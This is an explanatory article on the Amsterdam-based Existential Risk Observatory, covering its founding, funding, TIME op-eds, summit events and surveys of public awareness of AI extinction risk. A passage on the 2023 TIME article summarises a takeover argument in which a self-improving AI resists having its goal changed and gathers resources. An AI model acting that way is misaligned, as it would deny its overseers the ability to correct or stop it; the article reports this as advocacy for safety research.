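# The Existential Risk Observatory and its campaign on AI extinction risk

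## What is the Existential Risk Observatory, and why does it campaign?

The Existential Risk Observatory is a small nonprofit foundation in Amsterdam that tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. Otto Barten, a physicist and engineer, founded it in May 2021 and became its director. The foundation places articles in newspapers and magazines, organises debates and surveys what people believe about the risk. Since 2024 it has also promoted an international treaty that would pause AI development under set conditions.

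An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. LessWrong's *Existential risk*, a reference entry on a forum about reasoning and AI, quotes his definition, which covers any outcome that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "drastically curtail its potential" for good. The loss must be permanent, so a war that killed half of humanity would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. An outcome can also qualify without any deaths, as a worldwide tyranny would if nobody could ever overthrow it.

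Some scholars dispute how the field uses the idea of existential risk. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value, and that it rests on utilitarian and longtermist assumptions (roughly, that welfare should be summed across everyone, including people in the far future) which most people do not hold. The observatory mostly avoids this dispute. Its stated aim in 2021 was to reduce the risk of human extinction, which people can support without a theory of the far future.

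Much of its later work concerns one route to such an outcome, loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. An ordinary software fault, however damaging, doesn't count because someone can still switch the program off or repair it. The fear is that a sufficiently capable AI system could prevent people from doing either. Loss of control would not necessarily lead to extinction, but it would leave people without the usual means of avoiding it.

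### Founding and the turn to AI

Barten trained in physics and sustainable energy engineering, worked as a consultant, and founded and sold a start-up that dealt in smart charging for electric vehicles. He started the observatory after concluding that existential risks mattered even more than climate change. Otto (2021), in *Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory*, presented the new foundation on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. (Otto is Barten, who posts there under his first name.)

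The first board had three members. Barten was president and ran the foundation day to day. Joep Sauren, an entrepreneur, was treasurer, and Marko van der Wal, who worked at a leading Dutch publishing house, was secretary. Four more people made up the team: a conference organiser with a background in psychology, a marketer, a researcher who came from social work and social theory, and Ben Bucknall, a mathematician whose job was to keep the information reliable. The team had the skills of a communications organisation, and the founders did not hide this. They looked for academics to write with, and later told people abroad who wanted to start similar organisations that motivation and some management experience mattered more than a research background in AI.

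The observatory at first covered several risks. Its first conference, in October 2021, included academics, a nuclear weapons activist and the head of a climate organisation, and its early paid social media campaigns tested messages about pandemics and climate as well as AI. During 2022 its newspaper articles came to warn mainly about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Otto's posts on the forum between May 2023 and May 2024 were about an AI pause, AI regulation and talks around AI summits. The foundation's mission in 2021 was "to reduce human extinction risks by informing the public debate", but by November 2024, when Barten appealed to donors on the forum, it had narrowed to reducing "AI existential risk" by the same means.

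### How publicity should lower the risk

The reasoning starts from a gap. Researchers who study existential risk understandably put research first, so explaining it to outsiders comes second, if it comes at all. Most people have therefore never met the idea. In 2021 the Existential Risk Observatory knew of no other organisation that specialised in bringing it to the general public. Articles in major newspapers would begin to fill the gap, and as awareness spread the founders expected a large increase in five things:

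- talent, as more people choose to work on the problem;
- funding, private and public;
- institutes that try to reduce the risk;
- priority, even among those who already know of the risk;
- diversity among the people involved, which should make the response more robust.

More of all five should then make a catastrophe less likely.

Priority is the odd item on this list, because people who already know of a risk learn nothing from another article about it. Awareness most likely raises priority through politics, since a minister who privately takes extinction seriously has more reason to act once voters do too. That link has since become central to the argument. Barten wrote in 2024 that low awareness is a major reason why laws that would reduce the risk do not pass: "Why solve a problem one does not see in the first place?" His example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed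 safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The example fits his claim poorly, because voters' ignorance did not stop the state legislature from passing the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and wider public concern might have made that veto politically harder.

In July 2023 Barten and Meindertsma wrote in TIME magazine that the existential risks of AI were "now widely recognized", and pointed to the UN Secretary-General and the British prime minister. Sixteen months later Barten put awareness among the American public at about 15%, by the observatory's own measurements. Both statements can be true, but together they suggest that leaders may take up the subject well before the public does. If so, raising mass awareness is not the only way to reach leaders, and it may not be the quickest.

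The observatory had already moved some way towards this view. In 2022 it reported that people were informed mostly through personal contact, so its task was to reach those who lead the public debate, who would then inform others. It held an "existential risk drink" where journalists, opinion leaders and effective altruists could talk to one another, and it thought the evening had worked very well. It wanted key figures to hear accurate information from several sides and see that others took it seriously. By this reasoning, a newspaper article informs its readers and also gives a columnist or a politician some reason to think the subject respectable.

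The observatory's initial target covered only the first of these steps. It aimed to raise the number of relevant articles in major Dutch news outlets by at least 25% by the end of March 2022. It counted seven articles on existential risk and AI that had appeared in the national print media in 2021 without its help, and added two of its own, a rise of 29%. Seven is a small base, and a count of articles doesn't measure whether talent, money or political priority followed. Otto openly presented it as a belief that they would, and gave no evidence from an earlier campaign on this or any other risk. He also didn't mention that the five gains could work against the campaign's purpose, because news that a technology may become powerful enough to end humanity can attract people who want to build it as well as people who want to restrain it.

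### Newspapers first, in two countries

Otto preferred traditional media to social media for two reasons. A newspaper article leaves room for a careful message, whereas to get noticed, a social media post may have to be more sensational than its author would like. A newspaper also gives the message credibility and an audience. Op-eds, which are opinion articles by people outside the paper's staff, were also attractive because they carry much less risk that journalists will misquote the writer or distort their words to fit a story. Fear of this led many effective altruists to avoid the press. The observatory also reached about 300,000 people through paid social media campaigns, partly to promote its articles and partly to learn which message worked best.

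The observatory began in the Netherlands because its founders knew people there. It wanted to expand in 2022, so it compared six countries on two criteria. "Necessity" meant how important it was to raise awareness in a country. This depended mainly on the size of the country's economy, since richer countries can fund more research, and on its influence on regulation. It depended less on how neglected the subject was and how dangerous spreading information might be. "Capacity" meant the observatory's chance of success, given the languages its people spoke, whom they knew and how well they understood the local media.

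| Country | Necessity | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Relatively low | Relatively high |
| Germany | Medium | Medium |
| France | Medium | Low |
| United Kingdom | Low | Medium |
| United States | High | Medium |
| China | High | Low |

The observatory chose the Netherlands and the United States. The Netherlands scored poorly on necessity, but the founders thought they were most likely to get results there, such as more research into existential risk, and could learn lessons to use elsewhere. The United States had money for research and one of the largest concentrations of AGI developers, and articles published there could reach readers worldwide. There were also so few articles on the subject there that a small organisation could still noticeably increase the number.

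These judgements are rough, and the one about the United Kingdom was soon out of date. The country got the lowest mark for necessity, but in November 2023 its government hosted the first AI Safety Summit, and the observatory went there to hold an event alongside it. By then the observatory was trying to reach governments, and a ranking that gave so much weight to research budgets was a poor way to predict where they would meet. China is a more lasting problem, because the observatory thought awareness there mattered as much as in the United States but saw little chance of raising it. That is a serious difficulty for an organisation that now wants an international treaty.

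### Could the message do harm?

Barten knew that many of his first readers would be wary of publicity, and he listed their likely fears. Talk of extinction might cause panic or depression, make people passive, turn the subject into a party-political quarrel, or crowd out other important topics. He replied that these fears could already be checked, because books on existential risk and articles in The Guardian, The Economist and The New Yorker had been published. His team had looked at how people responded to such pieces on social media and, he reported, had not seen these effects to any significant extent.

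That is some evidence against panic, which people tend to express loudly, but it is weak evidence against the other fears. The team did not report how many responses it read or how it judged them, and people who comment on an article are a small and unusual part of its readership. Someone who quietly gives up after reading that humanity may die out does not leave a comment. Crowding out would show up in what newspapers stop covering, not in the comments. Politicisation is the hardest to rule out this way because it tends to arrive when a subject becomes prominent enough to fight over, so a few dozen articles on an obscure topic cannot show whether a successful campaign would cause it.

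The founders also addressed information hazards, the dangers that come from spreading true information. For example, an article on engineered pandemics could teach a reader how to start one. The founders consulted leading existential risk organisations, studied and copied the content and style of those organisations' writing for the general press, and undertook to leave out technical details and to "point to a weakness in the system that should be fixed". These precautions seem adequate for the observatory's present subject, because arguing that people might lose control of AI need not teach anyone how to make that happen.

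### Money and ties

At first the founders paid for the work themselves. At the start of 2022 the foundation still depended heavily on them for both labour and money, which it called a key risk. Outside support came that year through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a "virtual fund" that evaluates applications to help donors decide where to give. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) lists $44,000 for the observatory's general support in the first half of the year, from Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. This was one of the smaller grants in the round, and the largest was $1,274,000.

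Barten named two other past funders in November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made grants within effective altruism, and the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), a think tank. He described the support from all three as "relatively modest amounts" and gave no figures. The observatory then had reserves for about five months. He quoted these prices to prospective donors:

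| Work | Price | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Media | $35,000 | About two articles in leading outlets and ten supporting items |
| Event | $20,000 | One event, with venue, travel, hotels and staff hours |
| Research | $18,000 | One paper on the best form for the proposed treaty |

The media price is an estimate, since Barten could not cleanly separate media work from the rest. In the previous two years the observatory had published four articles in TIME and around 20 other items, twice what he estimated $35,000 would buy, so that work would have cost about $70,000 at his rates. That is very little money for advocacy, and it means that whether the work continued could depend on a single grant like the one from 2022.

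Some of the observatory's earlier funding has since ended. The observatory is not among the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed for the second half of that year, nor is it in the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) or *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The LTFF no longer exists, and EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* announces a Transformative AI Fund in its place.

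Two of the funders, Tallinn and ICFG, have also supplied speakers. Tallinn has taken part in the observatory's debates. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Announcing AISummitTalks featuring Professor Stuart Russell* and London Futurists' *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell* both list him and Annika Brack, ICFG's chief executive, on the panel for the observatory's event at Wilton Hall, next to Bletchley Park, on the afternoon before the 2023 summit. For another pre-summit evening, *AI Summit Talks navigating existential risk*, the organisers announced Tallinn and Eva Behrens, a policy analyst at ICFG. Tallinn's grant came more than a year before the Wilton Hall event; Barten gave no date for ICFG's. The field is small enough that anyone looking for prominent speakers on extinction will soon be inviting donors, but a donor's presence on a panel doesn't show that the campaign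 has persuaded an outsider.

Barten has even closer ties to PauseAI, a movement that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. He wrote the TIME article of July 2023 with PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma. PauseAI lists Barten as a member of its global board and as secretary of its Dutch foundation, which has a three-person board chaired by Meindertsma. The foundation's board members are unpaid but receive expenses. Tallinn has also funded PauseAI, with $20,000 in the 2023 list given through a programme called Lightspeed Grants.

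## How does it reach the public and politicians?

The observatory was unknown when it started, so it had to persuade editors to publish its warning. It first set up a website, a board and a legal structure, then looked for academics willing to be co-authors and hired a freelance press officer with experience in journalism. The team wrote op-eds with them, approached journalists interested in the subject, and kept submitting until a newspaper accepted.

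In 2021 the observatory got two articles printed, one in De Telegraaf, the largest newspaper in the Netherlands, and one in Het Parool, an Amsterdam daily. They raised the year's national total from seven to nine, which met the observatory's first target. Because the observatory accounted for the whole increase, the count shows that a newcomer could get such articles printed, but not that anyone else had begun to write about the subject.

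The observatory also pointed out that the two newspapers claim about 1.2 million readers, or roughly 12% of Dutch people between 20 and 65. That many people might have come across the articles, but the number who read them must be much smaller.

In 2022 the observatory published two more op-eds in a large Dutch newspaper, one of them with a co-author from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies. The op-eds asked the Dutch government for cheap first steps, such as more research into AI safety. The observatory reported that a leading columnist had since written about the extinction risk, and that another journalist was planning a major article and had proposed a public debate. It named neither of them and did not show that its op-eds had prompted their interest, but it had hoped for this kind of response. In May 2023 De Telegraaf ran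 a column in which Barten and Kritika Maheshwari argued for and against the statement that AI threatens humanity, according to Reletter's *Existential Risk Observatory Newsletter*, a directory entry with summaries of past issues.

### Four articles in TIME

Barten wrote his first article in TIME with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. It appeared on 27 February 2023, soon after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had startled reporters by threatening users and declaring its love for them. *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever* (Barten and Yampolskiy, 2023) argued that an AI able to do any mental task could also do AI research, and so help to build better AI, which would build better AI still. Nobody knows how to change the goal of such a system once it is improving itself. The system would have a reason to resist, since it could not achieve its present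 goal if people gave it a new one. Barten and Yampolskiy also expected it to acquire more resources, since these would help with almost any goal.

Barten and Yampolskiy gave the example of an AI that has to make a universal vaccine against a virus like the one that causes COVID-19. It might work out that the virus mutates less when there are fewer people, and so design a vaccine that causes infertility. They asked only for more researchers than the roughly 100 then working on the problem, more reading about it by people in positions of responsibility, and more openness from developers. When they reposted the article, they noted that several other news sites had reprinted it in full.

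In the second article, published on 20 July 2023, Barten and Meindertsma went much further, calling on governments to forbid the training of any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They argued that AI companies were relying on alignment, the attempt to make an AI's goals match human values, but that this problem was unsolved and there might be no second try with a superintelligence. They compared a conflict with such a system to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where you cannot predict his moves but know that you will lose.

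A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that he could easily beat a top chess program if it had to start without its queen. We also know from Carlsen's past games that he would win, but there are no past wars between people and AI to judge from. Another reader replied that an AI's speed and knowledge would be a large head start. The first reader's argument is stronger, because Carlsen and his opponent start on equal terms, and the dispute is largely about whether an AI and people would too.

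Barten wrote the third piece, *How to Hit Pause on AI Before It's Too Late*, alone. It came out on 16 May 2024, five days before an AI summit in Seoul. He no longer called for an immediate pause, but for one when AI comes close to being able to take over. He argued that a pause was easier than people thought, because only a few large companies could afford the biggest training runs, but that better hardware and algorithms would make it harder to enforce later. He also wanted an international scientific report on AI safety to grow into something like the UN's climate panel.

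In the fourth, published in TIME on 15 November 2024, Barten proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty to Donald Trump, who had just won the US presidential election. He named Ivanka Trump, Elon Musk and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson as people on Trump's side of politics who already took the danger seriously. Barten's demands had grown sharply in 2023 and then softened, partly because, he said, many people did not find an immediate worldwide pause politically palatable.

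TIME's list of Otto Barten's articles includes nothing later. All four ran in the magazine's Ideas section. Publication there brings prestige and readers, but the section takes outside contributions, and TIME warns that these may not reflect its editors' views.

Barten has also written for the American news site Salon (*Otto Barten*, Salon). In May 2025 he reposted an article from the South China Morning Post in which he argued that trade talks between the United States and China should prepare the way for an AI safety treaty. The newspaper is based in Hong Kong and publishes in English, so it helps the observatory reach some readers who follow Chinese policy, but hardly the Chinese public.

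Barten has less control over what others write about him. Fleming (2024) interviewed him for the Australian Journal of Work and Ideas in *Ban Advanced Future AI Before It Is Too Late?* and introduced the observatory as a think tank "dedicated to stopping [advanced AI] from ever emerging". Barten's article that May was about postponing advanced AI until it is safe. The difference matters to anyone who hopes AI will cure diseases, because a postponement would still allow advanced AI later.

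### Debates and summit talks

The observatory's conference in October 2021 had speakers from Harvard, the University of Groningen, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. From 2023 it focused on AI and tried to put experts, politicians and journalists on the same stage.

| Date | Place | Main speakers | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Pakhuis de Zwijger, Amsterdam | Stuart Russell (remote), two Dutch MPs | 320 seats, sold out |
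| 10 July 2023 | Pakhuis de Zwijger, Amsterdam | Connor Leahy (remote), one Dutch MP | Livestreamed |
| 10 October 2023 | Conway Hall, London | Roman Yampolskiy, Sir Robert Buckland MP | Over 250 |
| 31 October 2023 | Wilton Hall, Bletchley | Stuart Russell, Connor Leahy | 260 places, livestreamed |
| 21 May 2024 | Online, during the Seoul summit | Yoshua Bengio | Online only |
| February 2025 | Paris, around the AI Action Summit | Yoshua Bengio | 48 registered |
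| 30 May 2026 | Trafalgar Tavern, London | Talk by the observatory | 119 |

The Existential Risk Observatory wrote up the first Amsterdam evening in April 2023 as a blueprint for others. It planned for MPs to hear experts speak in public and be influenced by them. It had already met several MPs and their assistants, and it believed that mainstream press articles, a good network and sound policy proposals had all helped it get those meetings.

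The evening opened with an introduction and clips from documentaries. Russell, a professor at Berkeley and the author of a well-known book on controlling AI, then gave a talk by video link and took questions. Last came a panel of five:

- Queeny Rajkowski, an MP for the VVD, the largest governing party;
- Lammert van Raan, an MP for the Party for the Animals;
- Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy;
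- Nandi Robijns, an AI graduate at the Ministry of the Interior;
- Tim Bakker, a doctoral student in AI.

The moderator already knew the subject, and the panel members received the prepared questions in advance.

The observatory invited no sceptic because it feared that one might make the evening less effective, and it thought people could hear the opposing view in plenty of other places. Several people in the audience told it they would have liked more of a debate, and a reader of the blueprint suggested calling the event a "discussion" instead. An MP who has heard only one side will also be poorly prepared when a colleague argues the other.

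Both MPs asked for another meeting, and one proposed to discuss "what politics should do". The observatory cautioned that the MPs were extremely busy and that for them this was one issue among fifty. It hoped they would make time for more experts and use its suggestions in parliamentary questions and motions. It also quoted a journalist who said that existential risk from AI "is now suddenly a thing", and reported that another had interviewed Russell for a Dutch newspaper.

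Pakhuis de Zwijger, the debating centre that hosted both Amsterdam evenings, listed Brakel again for the second, along with Meindertsma and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, an MP for the liberal party D66. Leahy, the main speaker, runs Conjecture, a London company that works on AI safety. The observatory worked with him to organise its two British events that October.

The talk at Conway Hall was about the best and worst possible results of the coming AI Safety Summit. The Existential Risk Observatory presented the second talk, at Wilton Hall, as a chance for the public to join a discussion that the summit excluded them from, since governments had invited only about 150 people. David Wood, chair of the discussion group London Futurists, moderated, and the group expected some of the summit's invitees to attend. The panel included Hal Hodson of The Economist and Ron Roozendaal, a senior official at the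 Dutch Ministry of the Interior. The Existential Risk Observatory then held drinks in The Hague, attended by 32 people, for academics and policy makers to discuss what the summit meant for the Netherlands.

The Existential Risk Observatory announced that Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, would open the Seoul event. Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, gave the main talk. Three of the six panel members were journalists, from TIME, The Economist and the Dutch newspaper NRC.

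*A potential goldmine of unanswered questions* (Wood, 2024) lists all 88 questions the audience sent in, with the most popular first. The top question was what role the United Nations should play. Others included how to reach agreement when experts differ over remedies, and whether AI needed a documentary like *An Inconvenient Truth*. The sixth was whether informing the public or senior decision-makers is more important, which is also an open question in the observatory's strategy.

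Most of those who wrote seem to have accepted the danger already. At least four asked for advice on careers or funding in AI safety. Ten messages, probably all from one listener, promoted a "symbolic knowledge graph" that would let people inspect an AI's plans. A few people had doubts. One asked about the "fear mongering crowd", and another suggested that people might benefit too much from AI to want it stopped.

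Some complained about the event itself. One wanted people to stop interrupting the only woman on the panel, and another criticised the lack of diversity among the speakers. A third thought the account of a research programme was too detailed for an audience of policymakers, journalists and the general public. A fourth wrote that the speakers were "merely a talking shop" unless the theorists' work reached AI developers.

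The question "How exactly will AI 'kill' everyone?" came 54th. Two years later, the observatory centred its London evening, *AI Existential Risk Talk + Drink!*, on almost the same question. The observatory promised an overview of the different threat models, which it was preparing with FLI and MIT FutureTech, a research group. Barten announced that in January 2026 it had also worked with PauseAI to launch TakeOverBench.com, a website on how close AI is to being able to take over.

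### Signs of influence

The observatory claims that its events shaped the narratives of the AI summits. There is no known independent confirmation, and the timing makes this doubtful for the British summit. The 28 countries at Bletchley Park signed a declaration that mentioned "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Governments rarely write such a text from scratch at the meeting, so the Wilton Hall event on the previous afternoon probably came too late to change it. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had spoken about extinction five days before that event, on 26 October. This was after the Conway Hall talk, but he was quoting a statement that prominent AI researchers and executives had signed in May.

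PauseAI has its own account of the summit's origins. Its main aim was to get one government to hold such a meeting, and it points out that Britain announced one five weeks after PauseAI's first protest. In both cases, the evidence of influence is mostly the timing of events.

The later summits do little to support the claim. The observatory complained in its invitation to the Paris debate, *AI Safety Debate with prof. Yoshua Bengio*, that the summit was paying relatively little attention to how people would keep control of AI, so any effect its earlier events had on the narrative had not lasted.

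*Losgeslagen superintelligentie* (van Heezik, 2023), a long, critical article in the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, is the clearest independent mention of the observatory in the Dutch press. Van Heezik described a strong lobby that had brought concern about extinction into British and American policy. He named Barten and the observatory as part of the movement, but explained Sunak's interest mainly through other people, including Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had warned of "God-like AI" in the Financial Times before the government put him in charge of its AI taskforce. Van Heezik also called Barten a student, although Barten was an engineer who had already sold a company, so van Heezik had probably not looked closely at the observatory.

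His article also describes the resistance the message met in the Netherlands. Meindertsma had helped start a Dutch petition for political control of AI, which the observatory supported. He told van Heezik that his first draft gave existential risk more space, and that he shifted the emphasis to bias, disinformation and privacy because fewer people would have signed otherwise. The digital rights groups Waag Futurelab and Bits of Freedom still refused to sign. Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms and helps technology companies avoid regulation.

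In the Dutch parliament, the observatory is most likely to have influenced a motion by Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023), which asked the government to see how it could encourage research into AI safety. Every party supported the motion, and the observatory's op-eds had asked for much the same. But Dekker-Abdulaziz based it on a warning by the Scientific Council for Government Policy, an official advisory body, that AI should fit society's norms and values. The op-eds or the observatory's meetings with MPs may have played a part, but its debates cannot have, because parliament passed the motion before the first one. Dekker-Abdulaziz later joined the panel of the second debate.

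Rajkowski spoke about AI in parliament on 28 March 2023, the same spring she sat on the observatory's panel. According to the official record, Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie*, she mentioned chatbots that said they wanted to be human and a newspaper report that one had encouraged a young Belgian to kill himself. She asked the government to list AI's harmful effects on Dutch society but did not mention extinction, and she stressed that her party also wanted to talk about the benefits.

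A year later the central idea did appear, when Six Dijkstra (2024) warned in *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s* that people might lose control of advanced autonomous systems. Many better-known people had said the same by then, so it is difficult to trace the wording to any one campaign.

The subject has not become a political priority either. *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, a 2026 policy paper by Dassen, a Dutch MP for the pro-European party Volt, describes loss of control and calls for a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dassen found only three motions on AI in 2022 and an average of about 25 a year more recently, little more than half a percent of all motions. Over the same period, MPs tabled 916 motions on asylum.

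## What do its surveys show?

Since December 2022, the observatory has tracked how many people think of AI as a possible cause of human extinction. It has also tested how much a single article or video changes their answers. Those tests are its main evidence that work like its own makes a difference.

### Who thinks of AI without a prompt?

Unprompted awareness is the share of people who name AI when nobody has suggested it to them. The observatory asks respondents to list, from most to least probable, three events that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or "computers" counts as aware, but "technology" is too vague to count. The respondents are adults who live in the United States and speak fluent English, and they come from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies.

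Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results up to summer 2026 ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). The last column below shows how large a change must be for chance to be an unlikely explanation, at the usual 95% level.

| Survey | Named AI | Rise in points | Margin of error on the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | 5 | about 4 |
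| April 2024 | 15% | 3 | about 5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 9 | about 6 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | 10 | about 7 |

With 300 respondents, a result of 24% or 34% has a margin of error of about five points either way, and the difference between two such results is even less certain. Every rise except the one from 12% to 15% is larger than chance would easily produce. Barten also thinks, more tentatively, that awareness is now rising faster. Ten points in about eight months is faster than nine points in twenty, but with margins this wide the change of pace could be due to chance.

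The 2022 study included Dutch people, but the 7% figure covers only Americans. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, quote the observatory's first results as 7% for Americans and 11% for the Dutch. To one decimal place, the American figure first rose from 6.9% to 12.3%. Those percentages fit 24 and 43 people out of 350, so the first rise probably represents 19 more people. The Existential Risk Observatory described it as growth of 178%, but 12.3 is 178% of 6.9, so the growth was 78%.

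Barten attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and to what he calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, with its heavy media coverage. The observatory thought that coverage of ChatGPT might explain the first rise, and neither explanation includes the observatory's own articles.

He doesn't think the 34% means much by itself, because some respondents don't take every question seriously and some contradict themselves. He relies on the trend instead. That is reasonable if the sample's bias stays the same each time, but there is some reason to doubt that it does. Peter Wildeford, commenting on the first study, warned that Prolific's users are rather liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023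 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If unprompted awareness has also risen more among liberals, a sample with too many liberals will exaggerate the national rise.

Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put almost the same question to 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024. They also used Prolific, but they weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, region, voting and other characteristics. They estimated that 9% of Britons would name AI. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* gives the observatory's figure for Britain, from about the same time, as 19%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, which probably comes from the weighting or from how the two teams sorted answers. If the American figures are too high for the same reason, the true American share in 2026 could be well below 34%.

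The measure can also miss people who know the argument about AI well but name three other risks, as a reader objected in response to Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. Barten doubted that this mattered much, because he thought very few people have three other serious worries about extinction. But about nine in ten of the people whom Elsey and Moss surveyed gave exactly three answers. They estimated that 58% of Britons would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% pandemics. AI therefore has to displace another answer. Voters for the right-wing party Reform seemed the most likely to mention AI, and Elsey and Moss suggested that this might simply be because fewer of them mentioned climate change. Mentions of AI could likewise rise in the observatory's surveys as memories of COVID-19 fade and fewer people name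 pandemics.

### Why other polls find far more concern

People are much more likely to express concern about AI when a pollster brings it up. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) reported that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. That is more than double the observatory's figure from the same summer.

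Both figures can be right, because it is much easier to agree that something is worrying than to think of it yourself. Elsey and Moss found a similar but smaller gap in Britain. When YouGov gave people a list of threats in 2023, about 17% picked AI, nearly twice the share who would have thought of it unaided, even though YouGov's respondents picked fewer threats each. Elsey and Moss suggested that people may find the idea plausible only once they hear it, or may have already thought of it but feared looking silly if they mentioned it.

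The observatory's case for publicity depends on voters who care enough to press politicians, so the lower figure is probably more useful. Barten has wondered whether awareness would reach a tipping point, which research on other subjects puts between 10% and 25%. By his own measure, the United States has now passed that range. When the figure was 24%, a reader told him that raising awareness was almost finished. Barten disagreed because he thought majority support for rules aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely.

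### What a single article does

In the observatory's first study of media effects, by Alexia Georgiadis, participants answered questions, read one article or watched one video, and then answered the same questions again. There were ten surveys of 50 people, each using a different article or video. Seven of these items were in English, including a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and an article in Vox, and three were Dutch newspaper articles.

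In *Paper Summary*, Otto (2023) explains that the study counted a participant's awareness as having risen if they named AI among the three causes of extinction after leaving it out before, or if they moved it higher up their list. The share of such participants, which the observatory later called its conversion rate, ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item and averaged 40%. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised this estimate by 4.8 points more than articles did.

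A CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warnings did especially well, and two readers disagreed about why. Geoffrey Miller credited Hawking's reputation as a genius. Jakub Kraus pointed out that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, who spoke very well. With one group of 50 people for each item, the survey cannot show which explanation is right, because the items differed in length, speaker, outlet and format.

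The same difficulty affects the April 2023 follow-up, in which the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven items on 350 Americans. The items included the organization's own first TIME article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, and a TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk who wanted to shut AI development down.

| Item | Awareness rose in | Rise in mean estimate of extinction risk | Rise in concern, on a scale of 0 to 10 |
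|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping rogue AI | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on a pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| TIME, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| TIME, Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

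The observatory's own article raised concern about as much as most of the others, but it tied for last on the estimated risk of extinction. The observatory deserves credit for publishing this result. With only 50 readers, though, even the top score of 52% is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so most of the ranking could easily change in a second test.

The observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade people more. More than 80% of participants shown an item from The Economist, CNBC, CNN or TIME had some trust in the outlet, against 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. But the Fox News video was about the White House's response to concerns over AI, and it may have raised awareness less because it contained less about the risk of extinction. The differences between outlets may also be due to length, since longer items tended to do better.

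### Support for a pause

In the same surveys, the Existential Risk Observatory asked about a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Participants could answer "Yes", "No" or "Maybe".

| Proposal | "Yes", before and after | "Yes" or "Maybe", before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AI labs should pause | 24%, 39% | 61%, 73% |
| The US government should impose a pause if labs do not act quickly | 22%, 35% | 56%, 69% |

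The average share of clear supporters grew by more than half, although one of the Fox News items reduced it. People also became more likely to say they would vote in a referendum on a pause. The observatory concluded that most participants thought AI development should stop or that a pause deserved consideration. That is true only if "Maybe" counts as favoring a pause, since most people did not answer "Yes" even after reading or watching the item.

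PauseAI still lists an observatory finding that American support for a government-mandated pause rose from 56% to 66%. The 56% is the same as the share who answered "Yes" or "Maybe" in April 2023 before seeing anything, when only 22% answered "Yes". The 66% very likely includes "Maybe" answers as well.

Other pollsters have found high support with different questions. PauseAI also lists a Sentience Institute survey in which 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of development in 2026. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. A majority therefore seems to want more caution, but many of those people would not choose a complete halt if a milder option were available.

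### How far to trust the conversion rate

The main weakness of the before-and-after studies is the lack of a comparison group. In one sitting, participants read that AI might wipe out humanity and then had to name three things that might do so. Many would write "AI" because it was fresh in their minds, or because they could guess what the researchers were looking for. A comparison group reading about something else would have shown how many people change their answers anyway, and a second survey some weeks later would have shown how many still thought of AI.

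When a reader asked whether 300 people were enough, the observatory replied that a small sample is enough if the change is large. This is a good answer to the concern that the change was due to chance, but a larger sample would not remove the pressure on respondents to give the expected answer.

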